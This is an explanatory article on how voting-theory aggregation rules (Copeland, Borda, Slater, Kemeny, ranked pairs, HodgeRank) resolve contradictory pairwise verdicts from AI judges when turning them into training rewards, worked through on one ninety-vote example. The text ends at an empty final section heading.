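# Choosing a rank aggregation rule for cleaning AI preference feedback

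## What has to be decided when AI judgments contradict each other?

Rank aggregation combines many separate comparisons into one ranking or one set of scores. Voting theorists have studied it for more than two centuries. It now matters in training language models, the systems behind chatbots, because developers often use one language model in place of a person to judge the output of another. This model, usually called an AI judge, reads a prompt and two responses and makes a pairwise judgment about which response is better. Training requires numbers, so developers have to convert these judgments into rewards, which are scores that determine which responses training makes more likely.

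An AI judge may prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, in which case no ranking agrees with all three verdicts. The same can happen when a group of people votes, even if every voter is consistent. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) traces the study of such cycles to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. To get one ranking from contradictory verdicts, a developer has to overrule some of them, and an aggregation rule determines which.

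### From verdicts to rewards

Asking the judge to score each item out of ten would avoid the problem, since scores cannot form a cycle, but items of different quality can get the same score. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, trained tool-using AI agents to behave safely and considered a judge that labels each attempt "appropriate" or "inappropriate". When all attempts at a task get the same label, the agent learns nothing from that task, even if the attempts differ in quality. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two AI judges against a known true reward and found both more accurate when they compared two items than when they scored each one. The stronger judge gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half of the pairs derived from its scores were ties. Accuracy was modest in every format, and the items came from a reinforcement learning environment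 rather than from chat, but the finding helps explain why developers accept pairwise verdicts despite the risk of cycles.

The verdicts reach the model in training by two routes. One is group-relative training, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to the same prompt and each earns a reward relative to the others. The judge compares the responses during training, and a program turns its verdicts into one reward per response. *IRPM* (2026) describes this as a common way to use pairwise judges. Agarwal and colleagues use a very simple version. The model makes four attempts at each task, the judge makes six comparisons, and an attempt earns one point for a win and half a point for a tie. Its total is its safety reward, to which they add terms for format and length.

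The widely used algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization) then converts each reward into an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the judge is consistent and the four responses win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1.12, which gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and responses with negative advantages less likely. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the result depends on how the standard deviation is calculated. This example divides the sum of squared deviations by four; dividing by three would reduce the top advantage to 1.16. Implementations also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all rewards are equal.

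Some developers have the judge compare only some of the pairs. Training for NVIDIA's model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used sixteen responses per prompt, which make 120 pairs, so the developers arranged the responses in a ring and had the judge compare each one only with the next. A response's basic reward was the average of its helpfulness scores from its two comparisons. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a return to comparing all pairs, while *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes comparing every response with one fixed response from an outside model, Gemma 4. These shortcuts don't make the judge more consistent, but they mostly hide its inconsistency. Comparisons with a single fixed opponent can never form a cycle, and a ring reveals one only if all sixteen verdicts run the same way around. Developers face the full question of which verdicts to overrule only when the judge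 compares all or most of the pairs.

The other route uses a stored dataset. The developer collects verdicts in advance, records each as a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response, and fits a reward model to them. A reward model is a separate network that takes one prompt and one response and returns a number. *Constitutional AI* (2022) is an early example of this route with AI verdicts, which it used instead of human labels for harmlessness.

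The standard way to fit a reward model is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a score s and makes the chance of winning a comparison depend on the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a one-half chance of being preferred, and a difference of 1.39 gives the higher-scored one a chance of 0.80. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Fitting adjusts the network to make the stored verdicts as probable as possible. The penalty for each verdict is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. At a difference of 1.39, the penalty is 0.22 for a verdict that agrees with the scores and 1.61 for one that contradicts them, so a contradiction strongly affects the fit.

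Once fitted, the reward model replaces the judge and scores responses that no judge has compared. Small errors in these scores can have large effects during training. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when training pushes strongly towards high rewards, even a small gap between two responses' scores can shift a large share of the trained model's output from one response to the other.

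### A worked example

Suppose an AI judge compares each pair of four responses to one prompt, A, B, C and D, fifteen times. An AI judge can give different answers to the same question, so Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, for instance, query it several times per pair and take the majority. The examples for every rule use the same ninety invented votes, shown below.

| Majority verdict | Votes | Margin |
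|---|---|---|
| D over A | 14–1 | 13 |
| C over D | 13–2 | 11 |
| A over B | 12–3 | 9 |
| B over C | 11–4 | 7 |
| B over D | 9–6 | 3 |
| A over C | 8–7 | 1 |

The margin is the number of votes for the winner minus the number for the loser. The majority graph has one point per response and an arrow from the winner to the loser of each pair. If every pair has an arrow, as here, mathematicians call it a tournament. Real judges also declare ties. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves tied pairs without an arrow, and about 92% of comparisons in its tests produced an arrow.

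A cycle is a chain of verdicts that returns to its start. The example contains three:

- A over B, B over D, D over A
- A over C, C over D, D over A
- A over B, B over C, C over D, D over A

All three cycles include the verdict "D over A". The other five verdicts fit the order A, B, C, D, so "D over A" seems to be the mistake. But it is also the verdict on which the judge was most consistent, choosing D fourteen times out of fifteen.

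Cycles still affect the rewards if they are left unresolved. If a program counts majority wins, A and B have two each, C and D have one each, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then makes A more likely and D less likely, although the judge almost always preferred D to A. The result is even worse for a group of three responses in a cycle, because each has one win, every advantage is zero, and the judgments on that prompt have no effect on training.

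The same contradiction also causes a problem for the Bradley–Terry model. To match the 12–3 vote, A's score must be 1.39 above B's. To match the 9–6 vote, B's must be 0.41 above D's. A's score would then be about 1.79 above D's, giving D a one in seven chance of beating A, but D won 14 of the 15 votes between them. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, because the differences around any loop must add up to zero. The fitting procedure therefore produces a compromise, using a calculation that the developer may never have thought of as a choice.

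### Which verdicts to overrule, and what to return

A developer who wants a consistent order of the four responses can overrule only "D over A", which gives the order A, B, C, D. Alternatively, the developer can trust the 14–1 vote for "D over A" and overrule "A over B" and "A over C". This overrules two verdicts instead of one, but their margins add up to 10, less than the margin of 13 for "D over A". The order is then B, C, D, A, so response A moves from first place to last on the same ninety votes.

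Neither answer is a mistake, because they follow from different ideas of how to stay faithful to the judge. One idea is to contradict as few of its verdicts as possible, and the other is to contradict as few of its votes as possible. The best-known rules from voting theory (Copeland, Borda, Slater, Kemeny and ranked pairs) are based on these and other ideas, and they disagree about this example.

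Which idea is right depends partly on where the cycles come from. Liu and colleagues treat them as random error, in which case overruling a verdict cleans the data. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests instead that a cycle can arise from mixing several internally coherent orders. In that case, an overruled verdict may have been a genuine preference.

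Another decision is whether the rule should return a full or a partial order. A full order ranks every pair of responses, including pairs on which the judge was almost evenly split, such as A and C at 8–7. A partial order leaves some pairs unranked. For example, keeping only the verdicts with margins above 10 yields C over D over A and leaves B out. That is cautious and perhaps more faithful to the judgments, but group-relative training still needs a reward for B.

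Leaving a pair undecided is also difficult, because the remaining judgments can still imply an order. If the developer deletes "D over A" to leave that pair open, "A over B" and "B over D" still put A above D. The opposite extreme is to treat all responses on a common cycle as equal. Here the longest cycle includes all four responses, so they would all tie and every advantage would be zero.

The third option is to give each response a score, with gaps between scores that reflect how strongly the judge preferred one response to another. This uses more of the information in the votes, but it assumes that a 14–1 vote indicates a bigger difference in quality than a 9–6 vote. That may not hold, because a judge can be very consistent about a trivial difference.

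### How the choice differs from an election

Most of the rules under consideration come from the theory of elections, whose results apply only in part to preference feedback. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares elections with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An election has a fixed list of candidates, voters who often rank all of them, and a winner to find. A developer who collects preferences sees only a sample of the endless possible responses, gets judgments on some of the pairs, and wants a function that can also score new responses.

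That description fits the stored dataset better than it fits group-relative training, where the list of candidates is short and the judge can compare every pair. Four responses have only 24 possible orders, and a program can check them all, so a rule that would be too slow with hundreds of candidates may be usable here.

The repetition is new, however, because each prompt is a separate election and a single training step for *Nemotron 3 Nano* covered 128 prompts. One bad result does little harm if the rule's errors favor different kinds of responses, but if they always favor the same kind, their effect accumulates during training.

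The votes also differ from those in an election, because the example has one judge answering each question fifteen times rather than fifteen voters with their own interests. Fairness among voters, a central concern in election theory, therefore matters less than accuracy unless the developer combines several judges or the judge's verdicts are meant to represent people who disagree.

The model in training also writes the candidates itself. As Halpern and colleagues observe, a model's responses tend to cluster around a few kinds of answer, so one group may contain several paraphrases of the same answer. These near-duplicates can change the outcome under some rules, and their number depends more on what the model tends to write than on anyone's preferences. The rewards then change the model, and with it the candidates in the next round. The trained model's behavior is what ultimately matters,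 and Halpern and colleagues warn that a reward model with all the desirable formal properties need not produce a trained model that has them.

Training needs a number for every response, whereas an election can stop at a winner. A ranking alone doesn't determine those numbers. Rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 put four responses in the same order as rewards of 10, 2, 1 and 0, but the group-relative formula gives the second-place response an advantage of +0.45 with the first set and −0.32 with the second. Training would therefore make that response more likely in the first case and less likely in the second.

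## How does each rule rank the same judgments?

The five rules produce five different results from the ninety votes in the worked example. Copeland and Borda score each response and sort by score. Slater, Kemeny and ranked pairs build a whole order at once, and differ in which verdicts they overrule.

### Adding up each response's results

Arthur Copeland proposed his rule in 1951. It counts how many rivals a response beats. When there are no ties, wins minus losses gives the same order:

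Copeland(X) = rivals that X beats − rivals that beat X

Jean-Charles de Borda's rule is much older, from 1781, and he designed it for voters who each rank all the candidates. With four candidates, a voter's first choice gets three points, the second two, the third one and the last none. A candidate in first place on a ballot is ahead of three rivals, so the points are really a count of pairwise wins, and the rule carries over to a judge that only compares pairs:

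Borda(X) = sum of X's margins over all its rivals

A lost comparison counts as a negative margin. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) puts the two formulas side by side, which makes the relationship clear. Both add up one number per rival. Borda adds the share of votes that X won against that rival, while Copeland adds 1 if the share is above one half and 0 if it isn't. (Adding shares or margins gives the same order when the judge compares every pair equally often.)

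| Response | Beats | Loses to | Copeland score | Margins | Borda score | Votes won, of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | D | +1 | +9, +1, −13 | −3 | 21 |
| B | C, D | A | +1 | −9, +7, +3 | +1 | 23 |
| C | D | A, B | −1 | −1, −7, +11 | +3 | 24 |
| D | A | B, C | −1 | +13, −3, −11 | −1 | 22 |

Copeland's rule ties A and B above C and D, which also tie. Borda's order is C, B, D, A. Copeland's rule counts D's 14–1 win over A the same as A's 8–7 win over C, but Borda's subtracts 13 points from A for its loss to D, more than A gains from its two wins. C comes first under Borda although it lost two of its three comparisons, because it lost to A by only one vote and beat D by eleven.

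Copeland's rule gives at least two responses the same number of wins, as it does here, whenever the majority graph contains a cycle and every pair has a winner. With four responses, each can have 3, 2, 1 or 0 wins. If all four totals differ, the response with 3 wins beats all the others, the one with 2 beats the remaining two, and the one with 1 beats the last, so there is no cycle. The same argument holds for any number of responses.

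More cycles bring the scores closer together. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), Jiang, Lim and colleagues quote a formula for the number of three-way cycles among n responses:

three-way cycles = n(n² − 1)/24 − (sum of squared Copeland scores)/8

Here the scores are wins minus losses. When the judgments of four responses are consistent, the scores are 3, 1, −1 and −3, their squares add up to 20, and the formula gives zero cycles. In the example, the squares add up to 4, and the formula gives two cycles. It doesn't count the third cycle because that one runs through all four responses.

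### Overruling as little as possible

Patrick Slater proposed in 1961 to choose the order that contradicts the fewest majority verdicts. In graph terms this means finding the smallest feedback arc set, which Eades, Lin and Smyth (1993), in *A fast and effective heuristic for the feedback arc set problem*, define as a set of arrows whose reversal leaves no cycles. (Deleting the arrows works equally well if the set is as small as possible.)

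In the example, "D over A" is the only verdict that lies on all three cycles, so Slater's rule overrules it and returns A, B, C, D. The rule doesn't use vote counts, so the order would be the same if D had beaten A by 8–7.

John Kemeny's rule, from 1959, chooses the order that contradicts the fewest individual votes. For each pair, count the votes that favored the lower-placed response, and add these up:

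cost of an order = sum, over all pairs, of votes for the lower-placed response

Davenport and Kalagnanam (2004), in *A Computational Study of the Kemeny Rule for Preference Aggregation*, show how to restate this in terms of margins. Even an order that followed every majority verdict would contradict the minority votes, of which the example has 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 7 = 23, and no order can contradict fewer. Each majority verdict that an order overrules adds its margin to that number. The order that contradicts the fewest votes is therefore the one that overrules the smallest total margin.

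To find it by hand, consider where A stands relative to D. If A is above D, the cheapest order is Slater's, which overrules a margin of 13. If D is above A, the order has to break every chain of verdicts that leads from A down to D. There are three such chains: A over B over D, A over C over D, and A over B over C over D. The ways to break them all, without overruling more than necessary, are:

- overrule A over B and A over C, for 9 + 1 = 10
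- overrule A over C, B over C and B over D, for 1 + 7 + 3 = 11
- overrule B over D and C over D, for 3 + 11 = 14
- overrule A over B and C over D, for 9 + 11 = 20

The order B, C, D, A has the lowest penalty, 10, compared with 13 for Slater's order. It contradicts 33 of the ninety votes, while Slater's contradicts 36.

### Accepting the clearest verdicts first

Nicolaus Tideman proposed ranked pairs in 1987. The rule goes through the majority verdicts from the largest margin to the smallest. It accepts each verdict unless doing so would create a cycle with those already accepted.

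| Verdict | Margin | Decision | Order so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| D over A | 13 | accept | D, A |
| C over D | 11 | accept | C, D, A |
| A over B | 9 | accept | C, D, A, B |
| B over C | 7 | skip: C is already above B | C, D, A, B |
| B over D | 3 | skip: D is already above B | C, D, A, B |
| A over C | 1 | skip: C is already above A | C, D, A, B |

Three verdicts complete the order, and the rule skips the other three. Verdicts with smaller margins cannot displace one with a larger margin, no matter how many there are. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) used a variant of the rule to merge conflicting rankings from human volunteers for language model training.

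Schulze's rule is closely related. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) dates it to 1997 and lists the Debian project and the Wikimedia Foundation among its users. The rule compares chains of verdicts, and a chain is only as strong as its smallest margin (*Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems*, 2026). To place B and C, the rule compares the strongest chain in each direction. B's strongest chain to C is its direct win, with a margin of 7. C's strongest chain to B runs through D and A with margins of 11, 13 and 9, so its strength is 9 and C ranks above B. Doing this for every pair gives C, D, A, B, the same order as ranked pairs, although the two rules can differ on other votes.

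### Why A can come first or last

| Rule | Result | Verdicts overruled | Total margin overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | A and B tied, then C and D tied | 1, with 2 left open | 13 |
| Borda | C, B, D, A | 3 | 17 |
| Slater | A, B, C, D | 1 | 13 |
| Kemeny | B, C, D, A | 2 | 10 |
| Ranked pairs | C, D, A, B | 3 | 11 |

Slater's rule ranks response A first, while Kemeny's ranks it last. A has two wins and one loss, and the loss is the most lopsided result in the data. Slater's rule counts only the number of verdicts overruled, so it overrules the single loss and places A above everything else. Kemeny's rule also weights each verdict by its margin. Because A's two wins have a smaller combined margin than its loss, Kemeny's rule overrules both wins, and A falls to the bottom.

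Kemeny and ranked pairs disagree about B, which Kemeny ranks first and ranked pairs ranks last. Both accept "D over A" and overrule "A over C". They differ on whether to keep "A over B", with a margin of 9, or B's wins over C and D, with margins of 7 and 3. Kemeny keeps B's two wins because their margins add up to 10, which is more than 9. Ranked pairs considers judgments one at a time, from the largest margin to the smallest, so it accepts "A over B" before it reaches B's wins. It then rejects those wins because they conflict with judgments it has already accepted.

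Adding margins makes sense if each vote is a separate piece of evidence, because two weaker verdicts can then outweigh a stronger one. It makes less sense if the same quirk of the judge caused both of B's wins. The choice is also very close here. If A had beaten B by one more vote, 13–2, the margin would be 11. Kemeny's order would then contradict margins totaling 12, while the order C, D, A, B would still contradict margins totaling 11. Changing one vote out of ninety would therefore move B from first to last under Kemeny's rule. Slater's order would stay the same because A would still beat B.

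Borda's order is one swap away from Kemeny's. Borda puts C directly above B, although the judge preferred B to C by 11–4. Swapping them would match that preference without changing the order of any other pair. When every pair has a winner, Slater, Kemeny and ranked pairs never rank an item directly above one that beat it. Borda can, because C's score is a single sum that includes both its 13–2 win over D and its 4–11 loss to B, so the win can offset the loss.

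### When the rules agree

Most of these differences vanish if there is no cycle. Suppose the judge had preferred A to D by 8–7, instead of D to A by 14–1, and the other votes had stayed the same. Every verdict would then fit the order A, B, C, D. Slater's rule, Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs would all return that order because they would have no verdicts to overrule or skip. Copeland would return it because A, B, C and D would have three, two, one and no wins.

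Borda's scores would be 11 for A, 3 for C, 1 for B and −15 for D, which still puts C above B. Borda is unusual in that it can overrule a majority even when the majorities contain no cycle. A developer who uses it to remove cycles will therefore also change some judgments that were already consistent. Whether those changes improve the data depends on whether the margins reflect real differences in quality.

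If only some responses are on cycles, the other rules can rank only those differently. Davenport and Kalagnanam start by sorting the responses into groups, putting two responses in the same group if a chain of verdicts leads from each to the other. When every pair has a winner, every response in one group beats every response in the next, and Copeland, Slater, Kemeny and ranked pairs all keep the groups in that order. In a batch of eight responses with one three-way cycle in the middle, five responses have the same place under all four rules. In the worked example, all four responses are in one group, so this step doesn't determine the order of any of them.

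Some rules also become identical when the judge compares each pair only once, because every margin is then 1. The total margin of the verdicts that an order contradicts equals the number of those verdicts, so Kemeny's rule becomes Slater's. The sum of a response's margins equals its wins minus its losses, so Borda's rule becomes Copeland's, and a developer doesn't need to choose between them. Agarwal and colleagues asked the judge once per pair when comparing their four attempts per task.

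Ranked pairs has almost nothing to work with in that situation. All margins are equal, so the result depends on the order in which the program happens to go through the verdicts. With single votes in the worked example, the rule can return any of five orders:

- A, B, C, D
- B, C, D, A
- B, D, A, C
- C, D, A, B
- D, A, B, C

Every response comes first in at least one of these rankings. More votes per pair reduce the number of ties, but slowly. Wang and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt and, in their voting runs, asked the judge eight times per pair. Eight responses form 28 pairs, but eight votes allow only five margins (0, 2, 4, 6 and 8), so many pairs must share the same margin. Their published algorithm picks the pair with the largest margin and has no rule for breaking ties. If a program takes the first tied pair in its list, the order in which the model wrote the responses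 can affect the rewards.

### The same rules under other names

Developers often take a procedure from graph theory or statistics and end up with one of these rules without naming it.

Liu and colleagues clean their judgments with the heuristic of Eades, Lin and Smyth, a shortcut for finding a small feedback arc set. It builds an order from the outside in:

1. Move any response that beats all the remaining ones to the front, and any that loses to all of them to the back.
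2. If there is none, take the response with the most wins minus losses among those that remain and put it next in line from the front.
3. Remove that response, count again and repeat.

With tied pairs, the first step tests whether a response has no losses or no wins. The heuristic repeats the Copeland count after each removal. When every pair has a winner, a response that beats all the others also has the highest Copeland score, so taking it first is consistent with the count. Recounting distinguishes the heuristic from Copeland's own rule, because each removal changes the remaining scores and can break ties between them.

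In the worked example, A and B both start with a score of +1. If the program takes A first, B beats both remaining responses and C beats D, so the result is A, B, C, D, which is Slater's order. If it takes B first, the other three form a cycle and each scores zero. Whichever it takes next, the final order overrules two verdicts instead of one. A program that breaks ties by a coin toss would therefore find Slater's order half the time. Eades and colleagues promise only a good result, not an optimal one. A diagram in Liu and colleagues' paper shows a simpler version that sorts once by wins minus losses, which would be plain Copeland, including its ties.

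Liu and colleagues describe their order as an approximation of Kemeny's. Their graph records only the winner of each pair, without vote counts, so strictly it approximates Slater's order. Their description is correct when each pair has one verdict, because the two orders are then the same, but it would mislead a developer who collected fifteen votes per pair and kept only the winners. In the example, that developer would expect B, C, D, A and could get A, B, C, D.

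A greedy method from Davenport and Kalagnanam, designed as a shortcut to Kemeny's order because that can be slow to compute exactly, causes a similar confusion. The method selects the pair with the largest margin, fixes it in the majority's direction, adds everything that follows from the pairs fixed so far, and continues with the next undecided pair. For example, fixing "D over A" and "C over D" also fixes C above A. Ranked pairs follows the same steps, except that it checks implied verdicts later instead of filling them in early, and it produces the same order: C, D, A, B. This order has an overruled margin of 11, close to Kemeny's minimum of 10, but it puts Kemeny's first response last. Orders with similar overruled margins can still be very different, and training depends on the order.

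Wang and colleagues adopt this method and describe it as based on the Kemeny rule. Their program uses ranked pairs when a switch is on and otherwise sorts responses by number of wins, which is the Copeland rule. In the example, turning the switch on would replace a tie between A and B at the top with an order that has C and D at the top.

HodgeRank comes from statistics. Jiang, Lim and colleagues look for scores whose differences match the margins as closely as possible. Write m(i,j) for the margin of response i over response j, negative if i lost, and s(i) for the score of i. HodgeRank minimizes the sum of (s(i) − s(j) − m(i,j))² over all pairs, with the scores adding up to zero. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives for every response i:

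sum over j of (s(i) − s(j)) = sum over j of m(i,j)

n × s(i) = Borda(i)

The second line follows because the other scores must add up to −s(i), which makes the left side (n − 1) × s(i) + s(i). So when the judge has compared every pair equally often, each response's HodgeRank score is its Borda score divided by the number of responses. In the example, that gives 0.75 for C, 0.25 for B, −0.25 for D and −0.75 for A. Group-relative training divides by the standard deviation, which cancels this scaling, so HodgeRank and Borda produce identical advantages.

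The least-squares view also measures how much of the data the scores explain. HodgeRank's scores predict that D should beat A by 0.5, but the actual margin is 13. Over all six pairs, the squared margins add up to 430 and the squared predictions to 5, so the scores account for about 1% of the total. The method treats the rest as inconsistency, which includes more than cycles. A beat B by 9 and B beat C by 7, so scores that fitted both margins would have A beating C by 16. The actual margin of 1 therefore counts as an inconsistency, although the three verdicts agree on an order. Still, a share as low as 1% is a warning that the data barely support Borda's ranking of these four responses.

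HodgeRank handles missing comparisons better than Borda. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) points out that Borda needs complete and balanced data, because a response that the judge compared more often has more margins to add up. HodgeRank needs only enough comparisons to connect all the responses. Without the votes between A and D, it would score A 5.5, C 0.75, B 0.25 and D −6.5. The other five pairs therefore imply that A should beat D by 12, but the judge preferred D by 13.

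HodgeRank's ranking also depends on how the votes are converted into numbers. Liu and colleagues included a version of HodgeRank among their baselines, with verdicts of +1, −1, and 0 for a tie as inputs. By the same derivation, the result is the Copeland score divided by the number of responses, so it produces the same ties as Copeland. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* instead uses the logarithm of the odds, for example log(14/1) for a 14–1 vote. This gives lopsided votes more weight relative to close ones, and the example then yields yet another order: C, D, B, A.

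A 15–0 vote has infinite log odds, so *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* sets the value to zero and leaves the pair out of the fit. If D had won all fifteen votes against A instead of fourteen, the fit would exclude the judge's clearest verdict, and A would move from last place to first.

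## Are the contradictions noise or real disagreement?

Overruling a verdict to break a cycle corrects the data if the judge made a mistake, but it deletes a real preference if the judge applied two sound standards that conflict. AI judges produce both kinds of cycle, and the majority graph alone doesn't show which kind it contains. Most of a judge's mistakes don't form cycles, so no aggregation rule can correct them.

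### How often judges contradict themselves

Liu and colleagues had several AI judges compare every pair in groups of four responses from RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which each group has one preferred response and three rejected ones. They found a cycle in 5–9% of groups, depending on the judge, with rates of 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

The wording of the judge's instructions mattered about as much as the choice of model. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, four prompts gave cycle rates between 2.3% and 6.7%, and the judge agreed with the benchmark's labels more often under the prompts that produced more cycles. Ties probably explain this. Two of the prompts listed the same criteria, but one told the judge to pick a winner whenever possible and the other told it to declare a tie when in doubt. The cycle rate was 5.7% with the first and 2.3% with the second, because a tied pair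 can't be part of a cycle. Agreement with the labels also fell, from 82.0% to 76.8%, but the published algorithm counts a tie as a wrong answer. A low cycle rate can therefore simply mean that the judge picks a winner less often.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had LLM judges compare answers from three chatbots at a time, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo gave contradictory preferences on 4.0% of instructions when the chatbots differed clearly in quality and on 8.5% when all three were similar. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21–23% in every case. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was close to guessing.

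Some newer figures look much worse, partly because of the counting method. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of long answers to questions, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5, but it excludes triples in which two verdicts already rule out a cycle. For instance, if B beats both A and C, no verdict between A and C can create a cycle. With a consistent judge and answers in random order, about two-thirds of triples are of this kind. If the dataset excludes all of them, the rates as a share of all triples would be about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7%.

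Group size has an even larger effect. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, had GPT-4o compare ten responses per problem and found cycles on 64% of programming problems and 38% of mathematics problems. These rates don't require a worse judge. Suppose that there is a true order and that each verdict is wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one cycle is then:

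| Responses in the group | Pairs | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2% |
| 4 | 6 | 6% |
| 8 | 28 | 34% |
| 10 | 45 | 52% |
| 16 | 120 | 88% |

On this calculation, the rates for groups of ten correspond to error rates of 1.3–2.8% per verdict, and Liu and colleagues' rates for groups of four correspond to 1.7–3.2%. A developer who doubles the group size should expect many more groups with cycles from the same judge.

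Researchers also disagree about what counts as a contradiction. *TrustJudge* (2025) includes inconsistent ties, such as A tied with B and B tied with C while A beats C. A judge with a consistent scale can produce this pattern. If three responses deserve 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0 and the judge calls any difference below 0.6 a tie, only the comparison between the top and bottom responses has a winner. Definitions like this may explain why Xu and colleagues found that allowing ties increased contradictions, while Liu and colleagues found the fewest cycles with the prompt that most encouraged ties.

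All of these judges are older than the best models of late 2026, for which the rates may be different.

### Why most errors leave no cycle

Error rates of 2–3% would be very good for an AI judge, but they are too good to be true. Suppose the correct order of four responses is A, B, C, D and each of the six verdicts is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. Of the 64 possible sets of verdicts, 24 form a consistent order. Adding up their probabilities gives:

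P(cycle) = 1 − (1 − e + e²)(1 − 2e + 2e²)

Suppose the true order of four items is A, B, C, D, and the judge gets each of the six comparisons wrong with a small probability e. The chance of at least one error is about 6e, but the chance of a cycle is about 3e, because half of all single errors don't create one. If the judge wrongly prefers B to A, for example, the verdicts fit the order B, A, C, D. Reversing any other two neighbors also leaves a consistent order. Only an error between A and C, B and D, or A and D creates a cycle.

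In Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B failed to match the labels in 14–23% of the comparisons it judged, depending on the prompt. Independent errors at those rates would produce cycles in 33–47% of groups, but only 2.3–6.7% of groups had them.

This comparison is rough because the labels cover only the three pairs that include the preferred response, and some of the mismatches were ties. The prompt with the best agreement had 14.3% mismatches and a 6.7% cycle rate. About 8% of comparisons in the cycle tests ended in a tie, so if the same share applied here, the judge picked the wrong winner about 6% of the time. Independent errors at that rate would still produce cycles in about 16% of groups, or somewhat fewer after accounting for ties. That is more than the observed 6.7%, so the judge made many more errors than you would infer from its cycle rate.

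One reason is that errors cluster on close pairs. Responses of similar quality tend to be neighbors in the true order, and swapping neighbors never creates a cycle. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, four judges compared eight summaries of each of thirty documents. When Llama-3.1-70B judged coherence, 0.8% of triples were cyclic, or about 13 in total, spread over ten documents with no more than two in any one. An error between summaries d places apart creates d − 1 three-way cycles. Independent errors would sometimes reverse distant pairs and create several cycles at once, so the same 13 cycles would have fallen in about five documents. The wider spread suggests that this judge mostly confused summaries that were close in rank.

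Errors also differ by prompt. For Mistral-Small, the worst document had 17 cycles among its 56 triples, more than the 14 that coin tosses would produce on average. The paper calls such cycles both "sparse noise" and "not random noise". Both descriptions are partly right, because a judge can be close to guessing on a few documents and reliable on the rest.

A shared bias is even harder to detect. A judge that always prefers the longer response ranks every group by length, so its preferences never contradict each other. Liu and colleagues call this a systematic rather than random error, and their method isn't meant to remove it.

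Cleaning can therefore make the verdicts consistent without making them much more accurate. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* computed exact Slater-type orders and compared them with human rankings of the eight summarization systems. Compared with ranking by simple win rate, these orders got the equivalent of one more pair out of 28 right for Llama-3.1-70B and one fewer for GPT-4o-mini, with no change for the other two judges. Mistral-Small's ranking agreed with the human one on only about 15 of the 28 pairs, whichever of five ranking methods the researchers used.

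### How consistent standards can form a cycle

Now suppose that the judge makes no errors at all but cares about three things, each of which gives a clear order:

- accuracy: A, C, D
- clarity: C, D, A
- brevity: D, A, C

A beats C on accuracy and brevity, C beats D on accuracy and clarity, and D beats A on clarity and brevity. If the judge prefers whichever response wins on most criteria, its verdicts form a cycle, even though each criterion ranks the three responses consistently. This is Condorcet's paradox, with criteria in place of voters. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual version, in which three people rank three colors. That version applies directly when a developer combines several judges, or when the verdicts represent people who disagree.

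David McGarvey proved in 1953 that consistent voters can produce any majority graph. He adds two voters for each arrow in the graph. For "D over A", one voter ranks the responses D, A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, D, A. Both put D above A, and they cancel each other out on every other pair. Twelve such voters reproduce all six majority verdicts in the worked example, each by 7–5. A majority graph alone is therefore never proof that an individual voter was inconsistent.

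McGarvey's theorem covers only the direction of the arrows, so the vote counts can show more. A consistent order agrees with at most two of the three verdicts in a three-way cycle, so fifteen voters with consistent orders could give the winners at most 30 of the 45 votes. In the worked example, A's win over C, C's win over D and D's win over A total 8 + 13 + 14 = 35 votes, so fifteen consistent voters can't have cast them. A single judge that switched between consistent orders from one query to the next could exceed 30 by luck, but it would reach 35 on this cycle at most about 7% of the time.

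A third mechanism fits those votes better, in which the judge may use different standards for different pairs. Suppose it prefers the shorter of two responses unless the longer one is much more accurate. X is the shortest and least accurate, Z is the longest and most accurate, and Y is in between. The judge prefers X to Y and Y to Z because the first response in each pair is shorter and only slightly less accurate. It prefers Z to X because Z is much more accurate. It will give the same three answers every time, so fifteen votes per pair produce three 15–0 results and a cycle. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 work on people for the idea that inconsistency often comes from merging several criteria into one judgment.

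### How to tell them apart

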